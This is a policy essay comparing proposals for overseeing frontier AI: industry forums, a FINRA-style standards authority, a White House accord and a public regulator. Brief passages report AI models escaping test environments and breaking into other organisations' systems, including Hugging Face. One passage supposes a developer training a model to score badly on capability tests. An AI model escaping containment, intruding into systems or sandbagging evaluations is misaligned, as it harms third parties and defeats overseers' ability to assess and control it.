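|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Look for new risks, test security, and define when the company should not release a model | Share security lessons with other companies |
| Before release | Test for bias and foreseeable misuse; publish the model's "key ingredients", test results and limitations; build in safety features that are hard to remove | Test whether further training can undo the safeguards; use a licence that bans harmful uses |
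| After release | None for monitoring | Follow users' comments in public repositories and tell partners about serious incidents |
| Wider effects | Pay data workers more than their local living wage; give users a way to send feedback | Ask for the views of people the model affects indirectly |

There is probably no minimum for monitoring because the company cannot see what people do with their copies of an openly released model. If the company later added video, it should go through the questions again. For frontier models, the Partnership advises developers to begin with restricted access and a staged rollout before they consider open release, which is roughly what OpenAI improvised for GPT-2.

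The list would help a small company that had never thought about these matters, but it would be less useful to somebody checking the company's work. The guidance includes bias testing without specifying how much is enough, and it qualifies several practices with phrases such as "as appropriate". Two companies could follow it in good faith and do very different amounts of testing, so in that respect it is still closer to a detailed norm than to a standard.

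Its categories are also out of date. Under the guidance, a developer should consider the frontier category if its model can carry out commands or act directly in the real world. That was unusual in 2023, but leading models now do it routinely. The Partnership's examples still put ChatGPT and Claude in the middle category.

### Candour and breadth

The best argument for a companies-only body is that rivals will be more candid with one another than they would be in public. An engineer may describe an embarrassing failure to five counterparts who have had similar failures and can do something about them. If a regulator or a campaign group joins the call, each company has a reason to send a lawyer instead. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions.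 As the Forum's director, Meserole has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but it is plausible for urgent technical warnings, which could be delayed by a year while a new body is founded.

The clearest public example of candour concerns a threat that the companies share. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor breaks a company's terms of service by collecting its model's outputs and training another model on them. Preventing this has a safety benefit because, as Meserole pointed out, the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate, since each loses if rivals can copy its work cheaply. A company warning its competitors about a serious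 flaw in its own model just before a launch would be stronger evidence of candour. That may have happened, but the Forum has not reported a case.

A broader membership brings in people whom six large developers might not think to consult. The Partnership's guidance covers pay for workers who label training data, the needs of small developers and the opinions of people who are affected by models but never use them. The Forum chose to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, so it has little reason to take up these subjects. A broader membership also makes guidance harder to dismiss as self-serving, because people with no product to sell helped write it.

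Each form has a drawback. A large and varied group can most easily agree on general wording, and no sensible company would tell it about a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed. A small group of competitors can be specific, but outsiders cannot see what it leaves out. The Forum's founders saw the two as compatible and promised at the start to support the Partnership. Dividing the work makes sense because security teams can work out how to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, while a wider group is better placed to discuss what a developer owes the public before and after a release.

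### Which company decisions changed

Since neither body can compel anyone, each has to be judged by whether it got companies to do something they would not have done anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's best candidate for such a change is the spread of frontier AI frameworks, because all six of its members have published one. But the Forum itself traces the idea to late 2023, when it was only a few months old. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks then, and the research organisation METR published an introduction to the subject. More than a dozen companies, many more than the Forum has members, published frameworks after signing the Seoul Commitments, which are promises that developers made at an international summit in May 2024.

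The law could also explain later changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five moved in the same direction, although xAI is the only one that does not belong to the Forum. The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The Forum had published its reports on thresholds and third-party assessments about a year earlier. Those reports may have helped members write better frameworks, but members had evidently not adopted everything a critic would want.

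The Forum has probably had more effect on daily work that the public never sees. If one company tightens a filter after another reports a jailbreak, users are safer even if nobody announces the change. The Forum's research grants could also influence a release. If a developer added safeguards because its model did well on the virology test, the Forum could fairly claim some credit for funding the test, but the developer would still have decided what score was too high.

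In the best-known case involving the Partnership, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-2 before the Partnership did its work on publication norms, so that work did not prompt the decision. The effect of the Partnership's deployment guidance is difficult to trace because a developer can generate a list of practices without telling anyone whether it followed them. There is no well-known example of a company delaying or restricting a model because of that list. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, complaining that it had not seen the organisation change its member companies' attitudes.

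Supporters can fairly reply that this test is too strict. People who attend the meetings may raise a concern inside their companies months later, and no document will record where they got it. Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for law, as the companies' safety frameworks did for SB 53. But this is a better argument for starting with voluntary guidance than for relying on it alone, since California's legislators acted partly because voluntary reporting was uneven.

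Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, now want a body that does more than the Forum. They hope to launch this standards authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

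## The case for a standards authority funded by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private non-profit corporation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, yet it can fine them millions of dollars or put them out of business. This arrangement appeals to people who want more than voluntary guidance but doubt that a government agency could hire enough AI experts or move fast enough. But FINRA gets most of its power from Congress, and how much of the arrangement would carry over to AI depends on that.

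### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that polices American securities markets. In the 1930s it faced thousands of small dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges, far more than its staff could watch. In response, Congress passed the Maloney Act of 1938, which let dealers form associations to write and enforce rules for their own members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered under the act the next year. In 2007 it took over part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory work and became FINRA.

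Joining was voluntary at first, but the association could forbid members to give non-members the discounts that dealers normally gave one another, so a dealer who stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA now has more than 3,000 member firms and registers the roughly 600,000 people who sell securities for them.

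The firms that FINRA regulates pay it an annual charge based on their revenue, a small charge on the securities they sell, and fees for registering their staff. FINRA takes in more than $1 billion a year and receives no money from taxpayers. It sets its own salaries, so federal pay scales do not limit whom it can hire.

Examiners visit each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky FINRA thinks it is. Suppose an examiner suspects that a broker has been selling risky bonds to pensioners who asked for safe ones. She can demand the firm's emails and account records and make the broker testify. If anyone refuses, FINRA can bar them from the industry. If she finds a breach, FINRA's enforcement staff either settle the case or take it to a hearing panel, usually made up of one FINRA official and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC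 and then to a federal court.

The penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, at the time FINRA's largest penalty, for failings that included giving customers false information. Expulsion is worse, because an expelled firm cannot legally deal with the public.

FINRA's board includes governors from the industry, and small, medium-sized and large firms each elect some of them. Public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to the industry, must outnumber the industry governors.

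To adopt a new rule, FINRA must file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments and decides whether it is consistent with federal securities law. A difficult case can take up to 240 days from publication. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, rewrite its rules, remove its governors and, as a last resort, cancel its registration.

The SEC has had to discipline the private regulator too. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and had a duty to police those dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so, and it had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and fill at least half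 its board seats from outside the industry.

### Hassabis's proposal

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it). Most of the money would probably come from the industry, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for researchers and pay for the computing power to run large tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis did not say how many seats they would have, or whether they would outnumber industry members, as public governors do on FINRA's board.

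The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class" and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published its weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. This sensibly keeps the burden off small developers, but somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could decline to run them or train its model to do badly on them. Hassabis expected developers to want the designation for its prestige, which might well persuade a start-up looking for investors but would matter less to a company that already has hundreds of millions of users and wants to release its next model quickly.

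The body would encourage frontier labs to publish model cards, which describe a model and its test results. It would also encourage them to protect their systems against hackers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

Labs would share models for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. A company planning a release on 1 June could submit its model on 2 May, but submitting it on 30 May would also meet the terms. The body would test whether the model was dangerously good at cyberattacks or biology, and federal agencies and the US National Labs would join in on matters of national security. It could also test whether the model tried to deceive people or get round safeguards, and whether it reasoned in words that people can read. If the results were bad, the company could fix the model, delay the release or release it anyway.

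The company could no longer go ahead once the tests had been shown to work and passing them became a condition of deployment in the United States. Hassabis thought this change could come quickly, though he did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. FINRA's history suggests it might not be quick. Congress took 45 years to make membership compulsory, and even the voluntary association could offer its members a legal advantage, which is a stronger inducement than prestige.

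The tests would change about every quarter at first, as models outgrew the old ones. Developers would help design the early versions. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. After a release, developers would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses.

The body's most far-reaching power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if things became serious enough. This would address the race between companies directly, but Hassabis gave it only half a sentence. He did not explain what evidence would justify a slowdown, how long it could last or what would happen to a lab that refused. FINRA offers little guidance on these questions, because its job is to make brokers treat customers fairly and it has no say in how fast the industry develops.

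A review just before release would also miss harm that a model does earlier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists some such cases. Anthropic reported four in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents during testing. FINRA's examiners look at how a firm runs its whole business, not only at its new products. An AI body would need a similar right to inspect how developers contain their models during training and testing, but the essay did not propose one.

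### From a federal plan to a private one

By September 2026 the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order on it, but the plan had stalled. Stan reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have listened to the executives. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Congress was making little progress ahead of the November elections, so companies had few other ways to get common rules soon.

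The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their discussions before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a self-regulatory body. OpenAI credited the idea to Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

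The companies had therefore kept Hassabis's comparison with FINRA but dropped the federal oversight he had proposed, at least for the time being. None of them had ruled out a role for government. Amodei still wanted a public agency that could block a release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was calling for national and international standards.

Some people would see the lack of oversight as an advantage. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing, but that a regulator controlled by the White House would be the wrong way to provide them. The worry is reasonable, since an agency that answers to the president might go easy on a company he likes or punish one he has quarrelled with. Even the SEC has become less independent, because an executive order of February 2025 requires it to send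 significant rules to the White House for review. But standards set without the White House would not necessarily be independent, because the companies would still be paying for them.

### What the planned authority would do

李 describes four main tasks for the authority:

- It would support outside testing of models before deployment.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
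- It would work out how the labs should carry out safety promises that they have already made voluntarily.
- It would decide which auditors and audit firms are qualified.

The authority's most useful work may be making developers' existing promises more specific. In the Seoul Commitments, for example, developers promised to assess their models for severe risks, but the commitments, like the Partnership on AI's guidance, do not specify how much testing is enough. The authority could specify which tests count, when in a model's development they must happen and what evidence the developer should keep. An auditor could then check whether the developer had met those requirements.

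Incident reports also need common rules. If an agent escapes from a test environment but does no damage, one company may call it an incident and another a successful test that found a bug. The company that calls it an incident will then appear to have the worse record. Shared definitions would remove that penalty for candour, at least among the companies that adopted them.

In September the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, CAISI, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models and wanted to add to its tests. Nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work without duplicating it.

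An authority with its own laboratory could build up experience across several companies' models, and with industry money it could probably pay more than CAISI. But each developer would have to hand its unreleased models to an organisation that its closest rivals helped run, so the authority would need strict rules about what its staff could pass on. An authority that only accredited other people's tests could start sooner and hold fewer secrets, but it would depend on there being enough good testers to accredit.

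Membership was also undecided. The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority would choose. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry, with open-source developers having to meet rules they had no part in writing. A small membership also puts the three founders at a disadvantage, because they would accept delays and costs that competitors outside the authority avoided.

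No one had set out the authority's enforcement powers either. The working group had made more progress on who might run it. Its candidates for the leading posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg, and former White House advisers to Presidents Biden and Trump. For scientific adviser it was considering Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. It had not yet approached all of them. The candidates understand the tests and could get a hearing in Washington, but appointing them would not settle what happens to a developer that ignores the authority.

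As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. They may still meet their target, which runs into early 2027. On 12 October the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wanted to contribute to industry-wide standards and was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hoped the practices would later feed into formal technical standards. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so its advice could improve the standards, but it does not propose to supervise whoever writes them.

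### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House did get a different kind of agreement. On 29 September, five days after the news about the planned authority, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

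The text takes up about a page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
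2. An internal checking team. These staff confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside audit. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and see that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law one day, but committed to taking them either way.

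The accord is better than Hassabis's proposal in one respect. It covers training as well as release, so it applies to accidents like the one that led to it. In that accident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and code, during a safety test.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it is the most obvious agency to pursue a company that advertised its safety controls and then neglected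 them.

Another weakness of the outside audit is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. One developer might test for biological misuse every week with a large team, while another runs a short list of questions once before release. If both follow their own procedures, both can pass. Audits of company accounts are useful to investors because accountants check the figures against shared rules. AI auditors will need shared rules too before anyone can compare their findings.

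Reactions depended partly on whether people saw the accord as a beginning. Amodei called it "a start" and Zuckerberg used much the same words. Trump's adviser David Sacks was content that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*; Duball). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thought the accord was a positive step in many ways but left other questions unanswered.

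Under this arrangement, each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own directors, and no shared body judges them all. That probably explains why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it after opposing the federal plan. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that Meta or Nvidia would join an authority with the power to fail a model.

In December the companies added deadlines for hiring outside auditors (31 December) and for control standards and board reviews (January), according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. This is progress, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has met a deadline. But the order is awkward, because the auditors are due before the standards and probably before the planned authority can certify auditors. If the January standards turn out to be common to all six companies, the auditors will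 be able to measure each company against more than its own intentions.

### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

The planned authority and FINRA have similar tasks, but very different means of carrying them out. Hassabis's version falls between the two:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Planned Standards Authority, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | Federal oversight, with a later rule for US deployment | Agreement between companies |
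| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government; agency not named | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade with the public | Voluntary at first, then in effect compulsory for frontier developers | Undecided; three founding companies |
| Funding | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly the industry | Presumably the companies |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them after public comment | The body sets its own tests and updates them often | The authority sets them; no outside approval planned |
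| Inspection | Regular visits and the power to demand records and testimony | Tests of models up to 30 days before release | Support for outside tests; its own role undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Candidates for leading posts under discussion |
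| Appeals | To the SEC and then the courts | Not set out | Not set out |

Several of FINRA's advantages don't need a statute. Companies can agree to pool money, offer good salaries, write standards and accredit auditors. They could also give the public a majority on the board through the authority's constitution. An authority that did only this would still be worthwhile, because it would give developers a common way to measure risk.

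The first problem with the comparison is that the authority would have less power to punish than FINRA. FINRA's fines work because a firm that refuses to pay can lose its membership, and with it the right to do business. An AI developer expelled from the authority would lose its membership but go on selling its models. It could also resign before the authority reached a decision. The founders could sign a contract that bound them to pay fines and open their records, and a court might enforce it, but a company worried about fines would be unlikely to sign one that was hard to leave, and companies outside the authority would have no obligations to it.

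The small number of members makes expulsion harder still. FINRA loses little revenue when it expels a brokerage, but an authority with three main funders might lose a third of its budget by expelling one, along with access to some of the models it most needs to study.

Competition law is a less obvious difficulty. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their private wire connections to a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member, and gave him no reason or hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this broke competition law, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In 1975 it allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions, because the SEC did supervise those. So rivals may be able to act together under an agency's supervision in ways that would otherwise be illegal. Writing safety tests together probably carries little legal risk. A joint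 decision by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their models, or to shut a competitor out, would be much riskier. The authority would therefore need the government's backing most for the slowdown that Hassabis proposed.

Courts also generally refuse to let firms sue FINRA for damages over how it regulates them. The planned authority could not count on that protection if it publicly declared a competitor's model unsafe.

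When the dealers' association failed to stop its members from overcharging on Nasdaq, the SEC forced it to change. Nobody would have that power over the new authority. If it set its thresholds so low that every founder's model passed, journalists and academics could complain but could not order it to raise them.

Even with a statute, American courts limit how much government power a private body can use without an agency above it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought that expelling the firm first would probably be unconstitutional. Hassabis's body would face a similar problem once it could keep models off the US market. Congress would probably have to let an agency review the body's refusals quickly enough that a developer with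 a good case did not lose months of sales.

Supervision also slows the body's work. If an agency had to approve each new set of tests and took the 240 days that the SEC can take, the quarterly updates would arrive two or three versions late. The agency could instead approve the procedure for choosing tests and leave the tests themselves to the body's experts. It could still review a particular test if a developer or an outside researcher complained.

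Private bodies sometimes enforce standards without a statute. Since 2006 the major card companies have run a council that sets security rules for anyone who handles card payments. A shop that ignores those rules can face charges from its bank or lose the ability to take cards. This works because shops can hardly do without card payments. AI developers need chips and data centres, so the suppliers of those could in principle refuse to serve a developer that had not met the authority's standards. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Google, which rents out computing power, have this leverage. But refusing to supply a competitor is the sort of conduct that got the New York Stock Exchange into legal trouble, and Google also develops AI, so it would be deciding whether to supply its own competitors.

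## The case for a public regulator and the case against any new body

A government can enforce a rule without help from chip suppliers, because the rule binds developers that never agreed to it. For some people, that is reason enough to have a government police frontier AI. Others oppose any new body, public or private, because they expect it to slow American companies down or shield the largest from competition. Both sides must now consider what the US government has done since June 2026, which goes well beyond what it announced.

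### A regulator that can block a release

Anthropic at first campaigned only for transparency laws such as SB 53. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee serious dangers but not their exact form, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it later if it proves unsafe.

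Amodei wants mandatory tests for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could not block a release on any other ground, such as a model's political slant, and the law would have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

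This leaves private organisations a fair amount of work, though not the final decision. Private evaluators could run the tests under government supervision, an arrangement Amodei calls "regulatory markets". He did not say that only officials may write the tests for each danger, so the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could draft them and the regulator could adopt them. The FAA already does something similar when it accepts a software standard from RTCA, a private non-profit, as one way to show that an aircraft's software is safe.

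That decision matters most when a company wants to go ahead regardless. A developer can resign from a private authority and keep selling its model, but American law would still bind it. In CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a Washington think tank's annotated copy of the June executive order, Vivek Chilukuri argues that if companies that build the equivalent of cyber weapons can choose whether to involve the government, national security depends on the judgment and goodwill of a few firms.

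Criticism of self-policing grew in September 2026, as the three companies' plan became public. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan reports that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. Clegg's criticism is somewhat surprising, because he spent years defending Meta to governments. After a series of accidents with AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient and that the government needed mandatory reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents and a better view of the models that companies use only internally.

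The comparison with aviation is weaker on the tests. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear, but there is no agreed figure for how likely a model is to escape human control. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had trouble with this in its own safety framework. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the less important ones can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. The 95% is an impression, not a measurement. The problem would be worse in a statute, because Anthropic can rewrite its framework much faster than Congress can amend a law.

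A public regulator also does not always do the checking itself. The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, and one of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI regulator with few experts would also be tempted to rely on the developer.

### An international forum

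An American regulator could keep a foreign model off the US market, but it could not stop a developer abroad from posting the weights for anyone to download. Sam Altman's proposal in the Financial Times is aimed at that gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises it as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States would lead an international forum that certified countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets, and those that refused could lose it.

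The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept these inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Altman's forum would offer a similar bargain, with access to advanced AI models instead of nuclear technology.

The bargain would hold only while certified companies' models were much better than anything a country could get elsewhere. A government that could download a nearly equal model would give up little by staying out. Inspection would also be harder than it is for uranium, which is scarce and can be weighed, because model weights can be copied without removing the original. The IAEA cannot punish a country on its own and reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. North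 Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Still, the idea has some political support. Stan reports that on 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. His forum would, at least on paper, leave more room for private standards than Amodei's regulator would. If the forum certifies standards, other organisations can write them, and an industry authority would be an obvious candidate. It could then get its rules recognised in many countries without negotiating with each government.

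### Reasons for wanting no new body

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both publicly opposed the federal standards body, and Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men have a commercial motive. Meta might have had to follow rules that three of its rivals had helped to write, and developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if a body slowed them down. But a motive doesn't make an objection wrong, and writers at free-market think tanks have made several objections that deserve an answer.

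One objection is the cost of compliance, which is harder for small companies to bear. A frontier developer already employs lawyers, security teams and people who know officials in Washington, so it can absorb another round of paperwork. For a start-up with 40 employees, hiring three people to deal with a regulator is a serious expense. Amodei's remark about wasted compliance effort supports this objection, even though he wants more regulation.

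Delay is a separate complaint, because even a free test takes time. An early draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days with a model before release, which some industry officials thought far too long. Trump withdrew that draft at the last moment, reportedly after David Sacks warned him that it would slow the race with China. After the government held back two companies' models later that month, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory. A government test may not delay the release at all if it runs while the company is still testing the model, but if it starts after the company has finished, the company loses sales each day the test lasts.

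The complaint about incumbents is a bigger problem for supporters of an industry authority than for Amodei. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that a licensing regime can become a "competitive moat" around established companies. The institute prefers to let practitioners develop standards from experience, and accepts that this is slower and messier. Any expensive test favours companies that can pay for it, but the danger is greater when those companies also choose the test. A threshold that exempts weaker models, as Hassabis proposed, protects most start-ups, but not one that has just built a model good enough to compete.

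Some opponents also doubt the risks. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), a September post for the Cato Institute, argues that there are better ways to deal with the concerns than shutting down innovation. AEI's article accepts that powerful AI poses real risks but reaches similar policies. Doubt about human extinction is a poor reason to reject a body that tests for cyberattacks, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems by accident.

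Cato's writers do not oppose standards in themselves. Londono broadly welcomed the Joint Commitment and described it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. A week later, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argued that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could be used against speech that the Constitution protects. On this view, the public needs protection from the regulator at least as urgently as from the developers.

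*A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) applies a narrower test to the private authority. Frazier would accept new governance where a clear market failure affects AI research and adoption, or where uncertainty about the rules is holding back important development. The result of the test therefore depends largely on how certain the present rules are.

### What the US government already does

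The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can test for capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings.

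Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, added a second channel, run mainly by the Treasury and the security agencies. It works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
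3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

Every step is optional for the developer. Sacks secured the shorter window and the voluntary status, while Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser at the White House, pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the order, oddly, built much of what a mandatory system would need and then forbade one.

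The order has large gaps. It deals only with cyber risks, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it. James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that it also ignores models companies keep for their own use, and might encourage them to keep back more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added that developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find a problem. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

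CAISI has the most experience of this work, but the order gave it no leading role, which Daniel Remler of CNAS called "a mystery". Its position has since weakened. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered a change of terminology in September. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Developers can still get their models tested there, but outsiders learn less about the results, and fewer people would be in a position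 to resist a president who wanted a particular answer.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it made both models unavailable to the entire public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a general release about 12 days later.

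Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events together amount to a licensing system. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created one, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. But a company that has watched a rival lose its best products is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The government finished its framework for the "voluntary" reviews in August and has kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, listed questions that outsiders therefore cannot answer, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether a developer may still share its models with foreign governments.

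Conner worries about abuse. Under secret rules, for example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out. There is no evidence that officials have done this.

People who disagree with Conner about much else have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice. The prediction came before either company's trouble, so it is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also refers to licensing, and of the worst kind, but suspects that the administration was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic. If so, the episode is stronger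 evidence of the need for safeguards against favouritism than of any settled policy.

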